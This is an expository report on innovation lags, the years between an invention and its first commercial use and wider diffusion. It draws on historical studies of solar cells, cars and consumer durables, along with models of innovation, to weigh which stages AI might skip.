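# Where the years go between invention and commercial use, and which stages AI skips

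## What an innovation lag is and how its stages are marked

An innovation lag is the time between the invention of a technology and its first commercial use. Grübler (1996), in *Time for a Change*, cites an analysis of several hundred major innovations of the past two centuries in which the typical lag was fifteen to forty years. Widespread use came later.

Some forecasters expect transformative artificial intelligence (AI), meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, to arrive slowly because electricity, cars and computers did. Others reply that AI is software, and that much of what slowed the older technologies was building factories, laying wires and shipping goods. Both could be partly right. Judging how far each is right requires knowing what took up the years between invention and commercial use, and first, how to define when that period starts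 and ends.

### Four points on the timeline

An invention is the first working demonstration of a device, process or method, usually at laboratory scale. Commercial introduction is the first sale, or first paid use, of a product based on the invention. The innovation lag runs from the invention to the commercial introduction. Grübler's example is nuclear power. Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago produced a controlled chain reaction in 1942, and the Shippingport reactor in Pennsylvania began to generate commercial electricity in 1958, so the lag was sixteen years. (Grübler, following the economist Joseph Schumpeter, uses the word "innovation" for the commercial introduction alone, as do many older writers.)

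Sales takeoff is the point at which sales of a new product first rise sharply. It rarely follows immediately after the first sale and can come years later. Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007), in *Creating Growth in New Markets*, date the first commercial personal computers to 1974 and their takeoff to 1982, when sales rose 291 percent in a year to more than three million machines. Golder and Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly*, found that sales of new household durables rose by over 400 percent on average at takeoff. Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, attribute the slow years before takeoff to the crudeness of the first versions and say that sales climb once more firms enter and quality improves.

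Diffusion is the spread of a product among its possible users after commercial introduction, including the takeoff and everything that follows. During the diffusion of American nuclear power, the number of commercial reactors grew from one to more than a hundred, which supplied about 20 percent of the country's electricity by the mid-1990s.

These definitions are conventions, and other writers choose differently. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take*, found no agreed definitions of invention, market introduction and widespread use, and wrote their own. They date the car's invention to 1885 and its market introduction to 1908, when Ford began producing the Model T, a lag of 23 years. Bayus and colleagues have the American car market beginning in 1890 and treat the years from then to 1908 as the slow period before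 takeoff. With 1890 as the end date, the lag is only five years. Comparing the two studies can therefore mislead, because they define the stages differently, and what Gross and colleagues call the car's introduction is close to what Bayus and colleagues would call its takeoff.

### Six kinds of work and waiting

Between the first demonstration and ordinary use, people have to do several different kinds of work, and sometimes they simply have to wait. Each kind is a stage:

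- Research is finding out what is possible and how it works: the silicon solar cell grew out of Bell Laboratories' research on the transistor, according to a 1954 news story reprinted in Scientific American's *Celebrating the birth of the solar cell*.
- Engineering is turning something that works in the laboratory into a product that works dependably at a price people will pay: in the 1970s Elliot Berman, with help from Exxon, designed a cheaper solar cell that brought the price down from $100 to $20 a watt, by the account of the U.S. Department of Energy.
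- Scale-up is moving from a prototype or pilot plant to production in volume at acceptable cost and quality: in 1980 ARCO Solar became the first company to make more than one megawatt of solar modules in a year.
- Regulation is the rules and approvals that stand between a product and its market: a European restriction on generating power from natural gas, in force from 1975 to 1990, helped to keep a new and efficient type of gas power station out of Britain, as Gross and colleagues describe.
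- Complementary assets are the other equipment, skills, services and ways of working that a product needs before it is useful: Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, points out that the laser was of no particular use for telephone transmission without optical fiber.
- Market creation is finding out who wants an invention and what for, and then winning those buyers: patent lawyers at Bell Laboratories at first declined to patent the laser because they could see little connection with the telephone business.

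The stages are listed only roughly in the order they happen. Berman's cheaper cell came about twenty years after the first solar products went on sale, and Gross and colleagues stress that research seldom stops when a product reaches the market. Some historians doubt that separate stages exist at all. Still, the labels help sort delays by cause, even when several causes were at work in the same year.

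The choice of end date also determines which stages a study covers. Much of the research and engineering happens before the first sale. Building complementary assets and creating a market often continue long after it, since users tend to acquire skills and supporting equipment once they have a product to use. A lag measured to widespread use therefore includes much more of this later work than one measured to the first sale. Averages from studies with different end dates can differ by decades even when the researchers agree about the history.

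### The solar cell, dated several ways

The solar cell has an unusually clear record, and its lag can be anything from one year to 170.

The photovoltaic effect is the production of electricity in a material by light. The French scientist Edmond Becquerel discovered it in 1839 using two metal electrodes in a conducting solution. Some writers date it to the 1870s because William Grylls Adams and Richard Evans Day found it in a solid, selenium, in 1876. Charles Fritts described selenium solar cells in 1883, but they converted too little sunlight into electricity to run any equipment. In 1954 Daryl Chapin, Calvin Fuller and Gerald Pearson at Bell Laboratories made a silicon cell that could. Its efficiency was still only 4 percent according to the U.S. Department of Energy's timeline, or 6 percent according to a Scientific American report that year.

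The end of the lag is just as open to choice. Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the Bell telephone system, began selling commercial licenses for silicon solar technology in 1955, and early products included solar-powered dollar-bill changers. The first megawatt-scale solar power station went online in California in 1982. Gross and colleagues wanted to know when solar power began to matter for electricity supply, so they date the start of the market for grid-connected solar power to 1991 instead, when a German program paid 70 percent of the cost of putting panels on private roofs. They date widespread use to 2009, when German solar capacity first passed 20 percent of its peak.

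| Years from | to first commercial licenses (1955) | to first megawatt-scale station (1982) | to German grid-connected market (1991) | to widespread use in Germany (2009) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of the effect (1839) | 116 | 143 | 152 | 170 |
| Effect in selenium (1876) | 79 | 106 | 115 | 133 |
| Practical silicon cell (1954) | 1 | 28 | 37 | 55 |

Under the strict definition, which runs from first working demonstration to first paid use, the silicon cell's lag is one year. This figure depends on what counts as working. Fritts's selenium cells produced a current, and if they count as the invention, the lag to the same licenses is 72 years.

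The larger numbers are also correct, but they measure other things. Counting from 1839 or 1876 mostly measures how long physicists took to understand solids well enough to build a good cell, and the Bell team drew on work that their colleagues were doing for the transistor. The 37 years from 1954 to 1991 mostly measure engineering and scale-up, since solar cells were on sale for nearly all of that time. They powered satellites from 1958, and later offshore rigs and railroad crossings far from any power line. But they could not compete with power stations on price, which is presumably why the German government had to pay most of the bill.

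The 2009 date also relies on an outdated peak. Gross and colleagues used Germany's 2015 capacity of 39.3 gigawatts, their latest figure. German capacity has since grown far beyond that, so the same 20 percent rule would now give a later year. A lag that ends at a share of the peak can keep lengthening as long as the market grows.

### Dates for AI

AI is harder to date than the solar cell because the name covers a field of many inventions. Four events come up most often as start or end points.

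A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, whose connections adjust as it trains on examples. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of such units in 1943, but the first working demonstration is usually credited to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, which learned in 1958 to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. Deep learning means training networks with many layers of units. Researchers had built such networks in the 1980s, but deep learning is customarily dated to 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and convinced much of the field that the approach worked. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design used in most current language models, in 2017. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a transformer, on November 30, 2022.

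Counting to ChatGPT, the lag is 64 years from the perceptron, ten from AlexNet and five from the transformer.

ChatGPT is an awkward end point, however, because it was free at launch. OpenAI added a paid subscription only in February 2023, but it had been selling access to an earlier transformer model, GPT-3, since 2020. On the strict definition, then, the lag from the transformer to a paid language model is about three years, and the release of ChatGPT looks more like a sales takeoff, when use of an existing kind of product suddenly rises.

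A worse problem with the 64-year figure is that it runs from the start of a general method, the perceptron, to one late product of that method, ChatGPT. American banks were using neural networks to read the amounts on checks by the mid-1990s, so the lag for neural networks in general is under forty years. Most of the 64 years is the time that later inventions took to arrive, as is also true of the years between selenium and solar panels on German rooftops.

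The start of the lag also depends on which invention a forecast concerns. Someone who asks when AI will transform the economy may mean a system that can do most of the work of, say, an office employee without supervision. The lag would then start with the first working demonstration of that system, and people disagree about whether there has been one. The years since 1958 or 2017 would count as research time, and would be little help in estimating the delay between demonstration and commercial use.

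### What this means for forecasts

A historical average carries over to AI only if AI must pass through the stages that produced the average. Suppose the average lag in some sample is thirty years, much of it spent building factories. A forecaster who applies that average to AI assumes that AI also needs something that takes as long to build. That may be true of the chips and data centers that AI runs on, but it is much less plausible for the trained model, which a company can copy in minutes.

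The combined-cycle gas turbine, the gas power station mentioned above, shows how the lag can vary by country. General Electric installed an early version in the United States in 1949. Manufacturers sold the first large plants, to Japan and France, in 1970, a lag of 21 years. Britain ordered its first around 1990, a lag of 41. The machine had the same technical history in every country, and Gross and colleagues trace part of the British delay to the European restriction on gas. Treating 41 years as the natural pace of turbine development would build the effect of that restriction into every later forecast, while using 21 years for a product that does face such a rule would underestimate its lag.

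Dividing the lag into stages therefore does not necessarily shorten forecasts for AI. If AI skips a stage that took years in the past, its expected lag may fall. If a stage that barely delayed older technologies takes longer for AI, for instance because regulators worry more about it, the lag could grow. The time saved by skipping a stage also depends on whether that stage was delaying the others. Removing ten years of factory building saves little time if customers would have needed the same ten years to reorganize their work.

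Finally, averages of this kind come almost entirely from successful inventions. Gross and colleagues deliberately chose technologies that had reached wide use in at least some markets, and an invention that nobody ever sells has no lag to measure. Such inventions are common. Grübler recalls that nineteenth-century American inventors took out more than a thousand patents on devices to stop steam locomotives from throwing sparks and starting fires. None of them solved the problem, which went away when railroads switched to diesel and electric engines. A forecaster who uses an average lag is assuming that the invention will succeed, and has to argue for that separately.

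## The linear model of innovation and its critics

In the linear model of innovation, new products come from a fixed sequence of steps. Scientists do basic research, with no practical use in view, and then applied research, with a practical aim. Engineers develop the results into a product, firms produce it, and it spreads among users. If each step began only when the previous one ended, the lag between invention and commercial use would divide into separate periods, and a forecaster could subtract the ones that AI skips. Very few people now defend the model in that form, and some historians doubt that anyone ever believed it.

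### Where the model came from

Nobody has found a single source for the linear model of innovation. Godin (2009), a historian of science policy, writes in *The Making of Science, Technology and Innovation Policy* that people used, amended and attacked the model for fifty years while rarely citing anyone. He concludes that three groups put it together between about 1900 and the 1960s. Scientists and industrialists linked basic research to applied research, business schools added development, and economists added production and diffusion.

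The earliest full sequence of innovation stages that Godin found dates from 1928. It came from Maurice Holland, who ran the engineering and industrial research division of the US National Research Council, an advisory body that was campaigning to get firms to open laboratories. His "research cycle" had seven steps: pure science research, applied research, invention, industrial research (roughly what engineers now call development), industrial application, standardization and mass production. *The Linear Model of Innovation (II)* (Godin, 2009) reports that Holland called the years between a scientific discovery and mass production the "time lag" and judged research by how far it shortened them. He also thought there was "no surer method of forecasting industrial futures" than to study such lags.

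Holland's evidence was a set of very short industrial histories. The one for electricity began with Volta's discovery of current electricity (dated 1779, although Volta announced his battery in 1800), followed by Sturgeon's electromagnet in 1825 and Faraday's dynamo in 1831. Siemens then developed the technology, Edison applied it, and an industry worth $25 billion followed. Holland counted eight years for the car, from George Selden in 1895 to Ford in 1903, whereas Gross and colleagues count 23 from different start and end points. These histories are weak evidence for a sequence, since Holland chose one person to stand for each step, left out everything else happening at the time, and was trying to persuade firms of the value of research.

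Rupert Maclaurin, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied the history of the radio industry. In 1947 he described four stages: fundamental research, applied research, engineering development and production engineering. By 1953 he had changed the list to pure science, invention, innovation, finance and acceptance, partly because he hoped economists would one day be able to measure each stage.

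Many writers trace the model instead to Vannevar Bush, who directed the US Office of Scientific Research and Development during the Second World War. In 1945 Bush gave the president *Science: The Endless Frontier*, a report urging the government to pay for basic research, which Bush called "the pacemaker of technological progress". Godin finds only a rudiment of the model there. Bush claimed that applications depend on basic research, but did not set out a series of steps or explain how one leads to the next. Bush also wrote that science by itself is no panacea, and Pielke (2020) points out in *A "Sedative" for Science Policy* that readers have tended to pass over this remark. Maclaurin did have a personal connection to the report, though. Backhouse and Maas (2017) describe in *A Road Not Taken* how Maclaurin served as secretary of the Bowman Committee, one of the groups that prepared material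 for Bush.

Official statistics then settled the list at three kinds of work. In the early 1950s Robert Anthony of Harvard Business School surveyed what American firms spent on research. About 8 percent went to research with no committed use, 42 percent to new products and 50 percent to improving existing ones. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research, adopted similar categories and described them as a sequence in which each stage depends on the one before. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, recommended the categories to its members in 1963. Godin thinks the model survived criticism because for a long time governments had figures on these three kinds of work and little else.

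Those figures do not show the order in which the work was done. They record what a country or a firm spent on each of the three kinds of work in the same year, so all three were going on at once. They also do not show how long each kind took. In 1962 the NSF reported that 68.3 percent of American research spending went to development, but development could have taken up a much smaller or larger share of the time.

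The seventeen lists from 1920 to 1974 that Godin collected also differ in where they place invention. Holland put it third of seven steps, after the research. In 1968, the economist Edwin Mansfield put it first of three, before first application and diffusion. Holland's "time lag" is longer than an innovation lag because it includes the years of research before the invention.

Mansfield's pairing of invention with diffusion has a separate history in anthropology. Godin (2013), in *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, traces it to a dispute over why distant peoples had similar tools and customs. Some anthropologists thought each people had invented them independently, while others thought the tools and customs had spread from a few places. Many eventually accepted both explanations as a sequence, in which somebody invents a thing and then it spreads. In 1927 Bronislaw Malinowski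 added that people always adapt what they borrow, so diffusion is partly invention.

### The chain-linked model

The best-known replacement for the linear model appeared in 1986 in *An Overview of Innovation*, a chapter by the engineer Stephen Kline and the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg. They objected that the linear model has no feedback to designers from testing, making or selling a product. In practice, designers learn a lot from these stages. Boeing's 707 beat its American rival, the Douglas DC-8, partly because Boeing quickly corrected early misjudgments about the airliner's size and range.

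Kline and Rosenberg also denied that research usually comes first. Most designers work with what they and their colleagues already know and turn to research only when that fails. At the time, engineers had no acceptable theory of why a bicycle with a rider stays upright, even after a century of building and improving them. They allowed exceptions, such as semiconductors and lasers, where new science opened up a whole industry.

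Their chain-linked model has five steps in a central chain:

- It starts with a potential market, meaning a need that somebody thinks a product could meet.
- Engineers then come up with an invention or, more commonly, an analytic design. This is a rearrangement or modification of existing components, worked out by analysis, to do a new job or do an old one better or more cheaply.
- They turn it into a detailed design and test it.
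- They redesign it in light of the tests and put it into production.
- The firm distributes and markets it.

So far this is another straight line, but without research at the start. Unlike the linear model, it also has links that run backward. Short feedback loops connect neighboring steps, so that a failed test leads to a changed design, and trouble in the factory leads to a product that is easier to make. Another loop runs from users back to the start, where their complaints and wishes shape the next round of design. A firm may go around these loops many times, both before and after the first sale.

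Research runs alongside the whole chain. Kline and Rosenberg divide science into existing knowledge and the process of adding to it, and say that designers turn to existing knowledge first. Their example is a car fuel system that would run on very little fuel and a lot of air, which requires mixing the two almost molecule by molecule. An engineer who wanted one would ask whether a known device could do the job, then ask colleagues, read the literature and consult experts. Paying for research would make sense only if all of that failed. An inventor, M. R. Showalter, had already patented such a system, although the science for optimizing it did not yet exist.

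The kind of research changes between design and production. Near the first design it may be pure science. During development it is more often about how the parts behave together, such as whether a new aircraft is stable as a whole. In production it is about how to make components more cheaply. A historian who allots a block of years to "research" at the start of a lag will therefore miss the research done later.

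The model has two final links. New science occasionally leads directly to a radically new product, and products make new science possible, as the microscope did for Louis Pasteur.

When science cannot predict how a design will perform, engineers have to build it, test it and try again. Kline and Rosenberg give new drugs and jet engine combustion as examples, and say that the speed of each round is critical in such cases. Much of AI development also works this way, because developers cannot predict from theory exactly what a trained model will be able to do. They can send users a corrected version within days, which gives them an advantage over aircraft makers, but the speed of each round does not determine how many rounds a product needs.

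The chapter relies mostly on examples its authors chose, but it also cites a tabulation of more than a thousand successful innovations. Almost three-quarters of them began with a perceived market need and only a quarter with a technical opportunity. This supports putting the market at the start of the chain, at least for successful innovations. Nobody has produced comparable figures for the feedback loops. Godin complains that models with many loops look more like modern artwork than a useful framework, and notes that statisticians have had little success in measuring them. The chain-linked model probably describes how people work more accurately than the linear model, but it doesn't include durations that a forecaster could use.

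### Whether anyone believed the linear model

The historian David Edgerton thinks the critics were attacking a model that no serious analyst had held. In *The 'Haldane Principle' and other invented traditions in science policy*, he takes the model to combine three claims: undirected research is the main source of new technology, innovation happens in sequence, and the resulting technology is the main source of economic growth. He argues that, apart from a few earlier references, academics invented the model in the 1980s to describe what people in the past had supposedly thought.

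Edgerton cites British scientific advisers. In 1948 Sir Henry Tizard, in effect the government's chief scientific adviser, said that industry's priority was to apply what was already known, and that a general expansion of research mattered less. Solly Zuckerman, who held the post from 1964 to 1971, had some idea that countries spending more on research and development did not grow faster. Edgerton says anyone involved knew that the big money went to large projects that developed existing techniques for the military and industry.

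Godin agrees with Edgerton about Bush but thinks the argument holds only for the label. Holland, Maclaurin and the NSF all wrote down the sequence decades before the 1980s, whatever they called it. This seems right, but listing steps in order is a much weaker claim than saying that undirected research is the main source of technology. The NSF came closer to the stronger claim. Its second annual report, quoted in Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear*, warned that more applied work without more basic research would yield only minor improvements to obsolete processes. The NSF had an interest in saying so, since its job was to fund basic research.

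According to a passage reproduced in Hudson's *Linear model of innovation*, the model was once quite influential, but its supporters never held it as firmly as the attacks on it suggest. That fits both Godin's documents and Edgerton's.

*In defence of the linear model* (Balconi, Brusoni and Orsenigo, 2010) accepts some of the criticism but argues that much of it rests on loose readings and a caricature of the model. A refined version could accommodate many of the objections. The paper also argues that the model is neutral about policy. The case for government funding of basic research needs other assumptions, for instance that firms will not pay for enough of it themselves.

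Some work does have to wait for earlier results, as the Bell solar cell waited for the physics of semiconductors. This is the part of the linear model most worth defending when dividing a lag into stages. Kline and Rosenberg agree that modern innovation is often impossible without accumulated science. But a particular design depends on particular results, so some engineering can start before all the research on a product is finished, which the caricature of the model wrongly rules out.

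### Consequences for dividing a lag

Historians can date a stage only by milestones, such as a patent, a pilot plant, an approval or a first sale, because those events leave records and most daily work does not. The work that a milestone marks usually began earlier and continued afterward. Kline and Rosenberg call it a serious mistake to treat an innovation as entering the economy on a precise date, because the product keeps changing. They cite a 1958 study by John Enos of four oil-refining processes, in which later improvements cut costs considerably faster each year than the original introduction had. Power stations burned seven pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour in 1910 and less than nine-tenths of a pound in the 1960s, yet few people could name an invention responsible. The savings came from engineering, but a study that divides time at the first sale would count that engineering as diffusion.

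Several stages also overlap. A firm can save time by setting up production before engineers finish the design, although Kline and Rosenberg warn that this is risky while the final design is uncertain. When stages overlap, their lengths add up to more than the lag.

The long gaps between milestones are probably the most misleading part of a timeline, because they can consist mostly of waiting. Chemists had largely finished the basic research for synthetic rubber before the First World War, but natural rubber was cheap between the wars, so firms had little reason to make synthetic rubber. The Second World War then cut the supply of natural rubber, and governments paid for development to meet military need. Almost thirty years passed between the end of the research and the start of large-scale production in the early 1940s. For much of that time the main obstacle was the lack of a market, but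 a timeline would show the whole gap as engineering and scale-up. The stages also came in an unexpected order, with wartime production lowering costs before a lasting peacetime market developed.

People developing a technology often cannot tell which stage they are in, and the end of the engineering stage is often clear only in hindsight. Kline and Rosenberg compare innovation to climbing a mountain on which each apparent summit turns out to hide a higher one. Engineers solve what looks like the last problem and then find another. Anyone who now judges that an AI system is one fix away from being a dependable product could be making the same mistake.

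Stages are still useful as types of work. Running a pilot plant and winning an approval are different activities whichever comes first, and it makes sense to ask whether a given product needs them. A claim such as "scale-up took eight years" is much less reliable, unless the records show what people were doing and waiting for in those years. This matters when a forecaster subtracts a stage for AI. A trained model needs no pilot plant, so that work drops out. But suppose a firm in an older industry took eight years to get from its pilot plant to its first sale, and for five of them the plant stood ready while the firm looked for customers. Skipping the plant would save at most three years, and an AI company could still need the other five.

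## How many years each stage took in the historical studies

To subtract a stage from AI's expected lag, a forecaster needs to know how long that stage used to take. Most researchers have timed only two broad periods, from invention to commercial introduction and from commercial introduction until the product sold widely. They did not time research, engineering, scale-up and the other stages separately. Typical figures are 18 to 30 years for the first period and 10 to 22 for the second. The figures vary partly because the products differ and partly because researchers chose different start and end dates.

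### From invention to first sale

The longest average, somewhere from 26 to 30 years between invention and commercial introduction, comes from *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* by Rajshree Agarwal and Barry Bayus. The study covered 30 products, from sewing machines to CD players, that went on sale in the United States over a period of 150 years. The figure is a range because later papers quote the result differently. *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2016) gives 30 years, while *Incubation of an industry* gives 26 to 28 years, but for this study and a second one together.

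Gross and colleagues found a much shorter typical lag. Across 13 energy and consumer technologies, the median time from the first laboratory test to market introduction was 18 years. Compact fluorescent bulbs and LCD televisions took five years, and grid-connected solar power took 37. Their technologies are mostly newer, with all but two invented after 1940. They also counted from the first laboratory test, which for many of the technologies came decades after scientists had established the underlying principle.

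An older study of only nine innovations, by the research institute Battelle, also found an average of 18 years from conception to realization (Klein 1977, *From Invention to Commercialization*). The videotape recorder took six years and the heart pacemaker 32. People usually conceive of a product before they can demonstrate it, so the lag from the first working demonstration was presumably somewhat shorter.

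Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, tried to isolate the wait after a product is finished. For 32 consumer durables sold in the United States, such as refrigerators, blenders and calculators, they counted the years from the last patent filed before launch to the first year of substantial sales. The mean was 8.3 years and the median seven. Fourteen products took five years or less. The electric knife reached substantial sales in the year of its patent, while the dishwasher took 23 years.

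Counting from the last patent leaves out most of the research and much of the engineering. Kohli and colleagues use the zipper as an example. The first zipper patent dates from 1893 and the patent for the modern version from 1913, but sales did not take off until the 1930s. Their method counts from 1913, so it omits the twenty years between the two patents.

*Innovations' Origins* (Golder, Shacham and Mitra, 2009) followed 29 radical innovations from initial concept to mass-market commercialization and found that this took an average of at least 50 years. It divided the time into conceptualization, gestation, early incubation and late incubation. These stages seem to mark how close a product was to its market, and engineers could have been at work during any of them. The 50 years are also longer than an innovation lag because they begin before the first working demonstration and end after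 the first sale.

### From first sale to wide use

Bento and Wilson report that the 30 products in Agarwal and Bayus took another 14 years, on average, to get from commercial introduction to sales takeoff. Bayus and colleagues later published dates for the slow early period of 30 markets, apparently the same ones, with takeoff coming the year after each period ends. Those dates give a mean of 13.9 years, which matches the reported figure, but a median of only ten. A few very slow products pull up the mean, including electric blankets (37 years) and piezoelectric crystals (32 years). CD players took off after two years.

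Gross and colleagues used a later end point, the 20 percent of peak use described earlier for German solar power. The median time from market introduction to that point was 18 years, but the video cassette recorder took eight and the car took 46. By this rule, American cars reached widespread use only in 1954, when households owned 53 million vehicles, about a fifth of the 258 million they owned in 2014. That is much later than most people would say, and it surprised Gross and colleagues too. They explain it by the growth of population and incomes, which kept enlarging the market through most of the century.

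Bento and Wilson studied 16 energy technologies, among which they include bicycles and washing machines. They measured the "formative phase" of each, which starts when a company first produces the technology commercially in series, rather than as a one-off, and ends when 2.5 percent of potential users have adopted it. The mean was 22 years. Catalytic cracking, a process for refining oil, took four years, and the stationary steam engine took 85. Without the steam engine, the mean falls to about 18. Bento and Wilson also calculated the longest defensible period for each technology, from the earliest sign of a start to the latest sign of maturity. The mean of those periods is 75 years.

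| Study | Sample | Counted from | Counted to | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Bayus | 30 US products | Invention | Commercial introduction | Mean 26 to 30, as later papers quote it |
| Agarwal and Bayus | The same 30 | Commercial introduction | Sales takeoff | Mean 14 |
| Gross and colleagues | 13 energy and consumer technologies | First laboratory test | Market introduction | Median 18 |
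| Gross and colleagues | The same 13 | Market introduction | 20 percent of peak use | Median 18 |
| Gross and colleagues | The same 13 | First laboratory test | 20 percent of peak use | Median 32 |
| Battelle, in Klein | 9 innovations | Conception | Realization | Mean 18 |
| Kohli and colleagues | 32 US consumer durables | Last patent before launch | First substantial sales | Mean 8.3 |
| Bento and Wilson | 16 energy technologies | First serial production | 2.5 percent of potential users | Mean 22 |
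| Bento and Wilson | The same 16 | Earliest possible start | Latest possible end | Mean 75 |
| Golder and colleagues | 29 radical innovations | Initial concept | Mass-market commercialization | Mean at least 50 |

### Why the medians do not add up

Gross and colleagues report a median of 18 years before market introduction, 18 after it and 32 in total. The medians for the two stages don't add up to the median total because each is the seventh-longest time among 13 technologies, and a different technology can be seventh in each ranking. Nuclear power has the median time before introduction, while wind power, solar power and the cathode ray tube television tie for the median time after it. The compact fluorescent bulb has the median total, having taken five years to reach the market and another 27 to reach wide use.

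By the same dates, the 13 technologies took a mean of 17.2 years before introduction and 19.3 years after it, for a mean total of 36.5 years.

The correct way to exclude early years from a forecast is to remove them from each technology separately and then find the median of what is left. Someone who thinks AI can skip everything before market introduction might instead subtract the 18 years before introduction from the total of 32 and expect another 14 years, but the median time after introduction was also 18 years.

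Subtraction also assumes that the later period would have lasted as long without the earlier one. Kohli and colleagues found that products with a long wait before substantial sales usually also took a long time to reach peak sales, with a correlation of 0.68. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise together, and 0 that they are unrelated.) Adding the length of the early wait to a sales forecast cut the average error from 33 to 26 percent. In the dates from Gross and colleagues, the correlation between the two periods is only about 0.2. If the same obstacle, such as a high price or awkwardness, causes both delays, a product that reaches the market sooner may just meet that obstacle earlier.

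### What held products back

Kohli and colleagues list twelve reasons why sales can stay low after a product is essentially complete. Ten of them fit the stages in this report:

- Engineering: developers may still be fine-tuning a product that is not yet good enough for most buyers.
- Scale-up: a firm has to organize suppliers, production and distribution. Chip makers, for example, need time to get steady output at acceptable quality.
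- Regulation: the law may require tests, as it does for prescription drugs, and tariffs can hold back goods made abroad.
- Complementary assets: mobile phones need transmission towers and computers need software. A picture phone is not much use until the people its owner wants to call have one too.
- Market creation: prices are high while volumes are small, and some buyers wait for prices to fall and quality to rise. Others find the product complicated, risky or at odds with their habits. Some have contracts that tie them to an older product, or do not want to waste the money they spent on it.

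The other two reasons concern the firms. A small developer may lack the money to promote its product. A large one may hold a product back to protect its existing sales, or may fail to see the market, as large firms did with successively smaller disk drives.

Only a few of these reasons involve making and moving physical goods, which suggests software could still face long waits. But the list doesn't include how many years each cause added, so it doesn't show how much of the 8.3-year average a software product would avoid.

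Kohli and colleagues connect the dishwasher's 23 years with its early date, later improvements such as a better pullout rack, the need for special soap, and ideas about cleanliness and who in the family does the washing up. The video cassette recorder, which needed recorded tapes, took 17 years. The electric knife, the trash compactor and the vacuum cleaner needed no complementary product and took a year or less. But room air conditioners had little need for complementary products and still took 22 years. Kohli and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious general law.

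Golder and colleagues also found that a stage lasted longer when different firms led product development at its beginning and its end. Perhaps each new leader has to relearn what the old one knew, or perhaps long stages give early leaders more time to run out of money or lose interest. Such changes were common, and 76 percent of the firms that brought out the first commercial version of an innovation never took it to the mass market themselves. These innovations did reach a mass market, so the 76 percent is a failure rate for pioneering firms, not for technologies.

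New firms may also end the slow period after the first sale. In all 30 markets that Agarwal and Bayus studied, the number of competitors rose before sales did, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*. More competitors can mean better products and more places to buy and use them. Sewing machines needed shops, and cars needed roads and gasoline outlets. Bayus and colleagues found that new firms were less likely to enter markets where prices were falling quickly, and warn that deep early price cuts could therefore delay takeoff. Golder and Tellis, in the study described earlier, concluded that falling prices bring takeoff forward. Whether falling prices speed up or delay takeoff is still an open question, and it matters for AI, where competition has been intense and the price of a given capability has dropped fast.

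### Ready substitutes

A ready substitute is a new product that can take over from an existing one without much change in infrastructure, institutions or the way people use it. Wind power is an example, because turbines could feed electricity into an existing grid. The steam engine was not a ready substitute, because it brought a new kind of power to mines and factories.

Bento and Wilson found a mean formative phase of 17 years for five ready substitutes and 31 years for six technologies that were not. This is weak evidence, because they sorted the technologies by their own judgment and the difference was statistically significant only at the 80 percent confidence level. The steam engine also accounts for most of the gap. Without its 85 years, the mean for the other five technologies in its group is about 20 years, only three more than for ready substitutes. One of those five, coal power,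 took nine years.

Gross and colleagues divided products in a similar way and found a difference in the same direction. Products that replaced an existing one took a median of 27 years from invention to wide use, against 35.5 for products that created a new market. In their clearest pair, the cathode ray tube television took 44 years and the LCD television took 20. The LCD television arrived in homes that already had a television and programs to watch.

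Most of this difference arose before the first sale. Replacement products took a median of ten years to reach the market, while new kinds of product took 21. After the first sale, the medians were 15 and 16.5 years. This suggests that new infrastructure and habits may not be the main obstacle, because much of that change happens after people start buying. Developers of a replacement may know earlier what the product has to do and who will want it. But five replacement products and four new ones are too few to settle which explanation is right. The cash machine and the video cassette recorder were new kinds of product, and each took less than thirty years in all.

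The finding is plausible even if the numbers are shaky, and its implications for AI depend on the system. A program that drafts replies inside a company's existing email software is close to a ready substitute, unlike an AI system that works well only after the company has reorganized its departments.

Very strong demand seems to have helped more than substitution did. Three of the four shortest formative phases in Bento and Wilson's sample were those of catalytic cracking (four years), jet aircraft (seven) and nuclear power (13). All three had links to the Second World War, when military buyers cared little about price and firms shared their intellectual property. Bento and Wilson also expected small, cheap technologies to get through this phase faster, since developers can try more versions of them, but the data did not support this. Quick iteration alone may therefore not bring AI products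 into use quickly, although nothing in their sample could be improved as quickly as software.

### What the samples leave out

Where the researchers say how they chose their products, these averages cover only products that succeeded. Kohli and colleagues included only successes because data on failures are harder to find, because managers launching a product want to know how it will do if it succeeds, and because other researchers had studied the same products, which makes the results comparable. The 30 innovations in Agarwal and Bayus all led to successful new markets, according to MIT Sloan Management Review.

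Leaving out failures probably makes the averages too short and hides the risk that a product never sells. AT&T began selling picture phone service in 1970 and gave up within a few years because hardly anyone subscribed. People did eventually take up video calls, but in 1980 that wait was not over, so a study of successful products done that year would have left the picture phone out of its average.

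Researchers sometimes treat the years a technology has taken so far as its total time to widespread use. Gross and colleagues give LED lamps 24 years, from 1992 to 2016, although LEDs made up only 0.6 percent of the light bulbs in British homes in 2016 and had not met the study's definition of widespread use. Without LED lamps, the median total rises from 32 years for 13 technologies to 35.5 years for 12.

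Products whose definition changes can also be left out of the data. Agarwal (1998) built an earlier data set from 46 products that two other economists had studied, and could not use 15 of them. It dropped DDT and cryogenic tanks because they had been discontinued, and nylon, computers and solar batteries because the trade directory had gaps in its listings or the definition of the product had changed. If the later list of 30 inherited these choices, it favors products that kept the same name and purpose for decades, unlike many AI products, which have changed one or the other within a few years.

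Kohli, Gross, Bento, Bayus and their colleagues also list no software, only household appliances, vehicles, power stations, materials and electronic devices. The nearest things are probably the cash machine and the video game, and both needed hardware. So the studies cannot directly show how long a product takes when anyone with a computer can have a copy, and any estimate for AI has to come from reasoning about which delays would still apply.

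### How much depends on the dates

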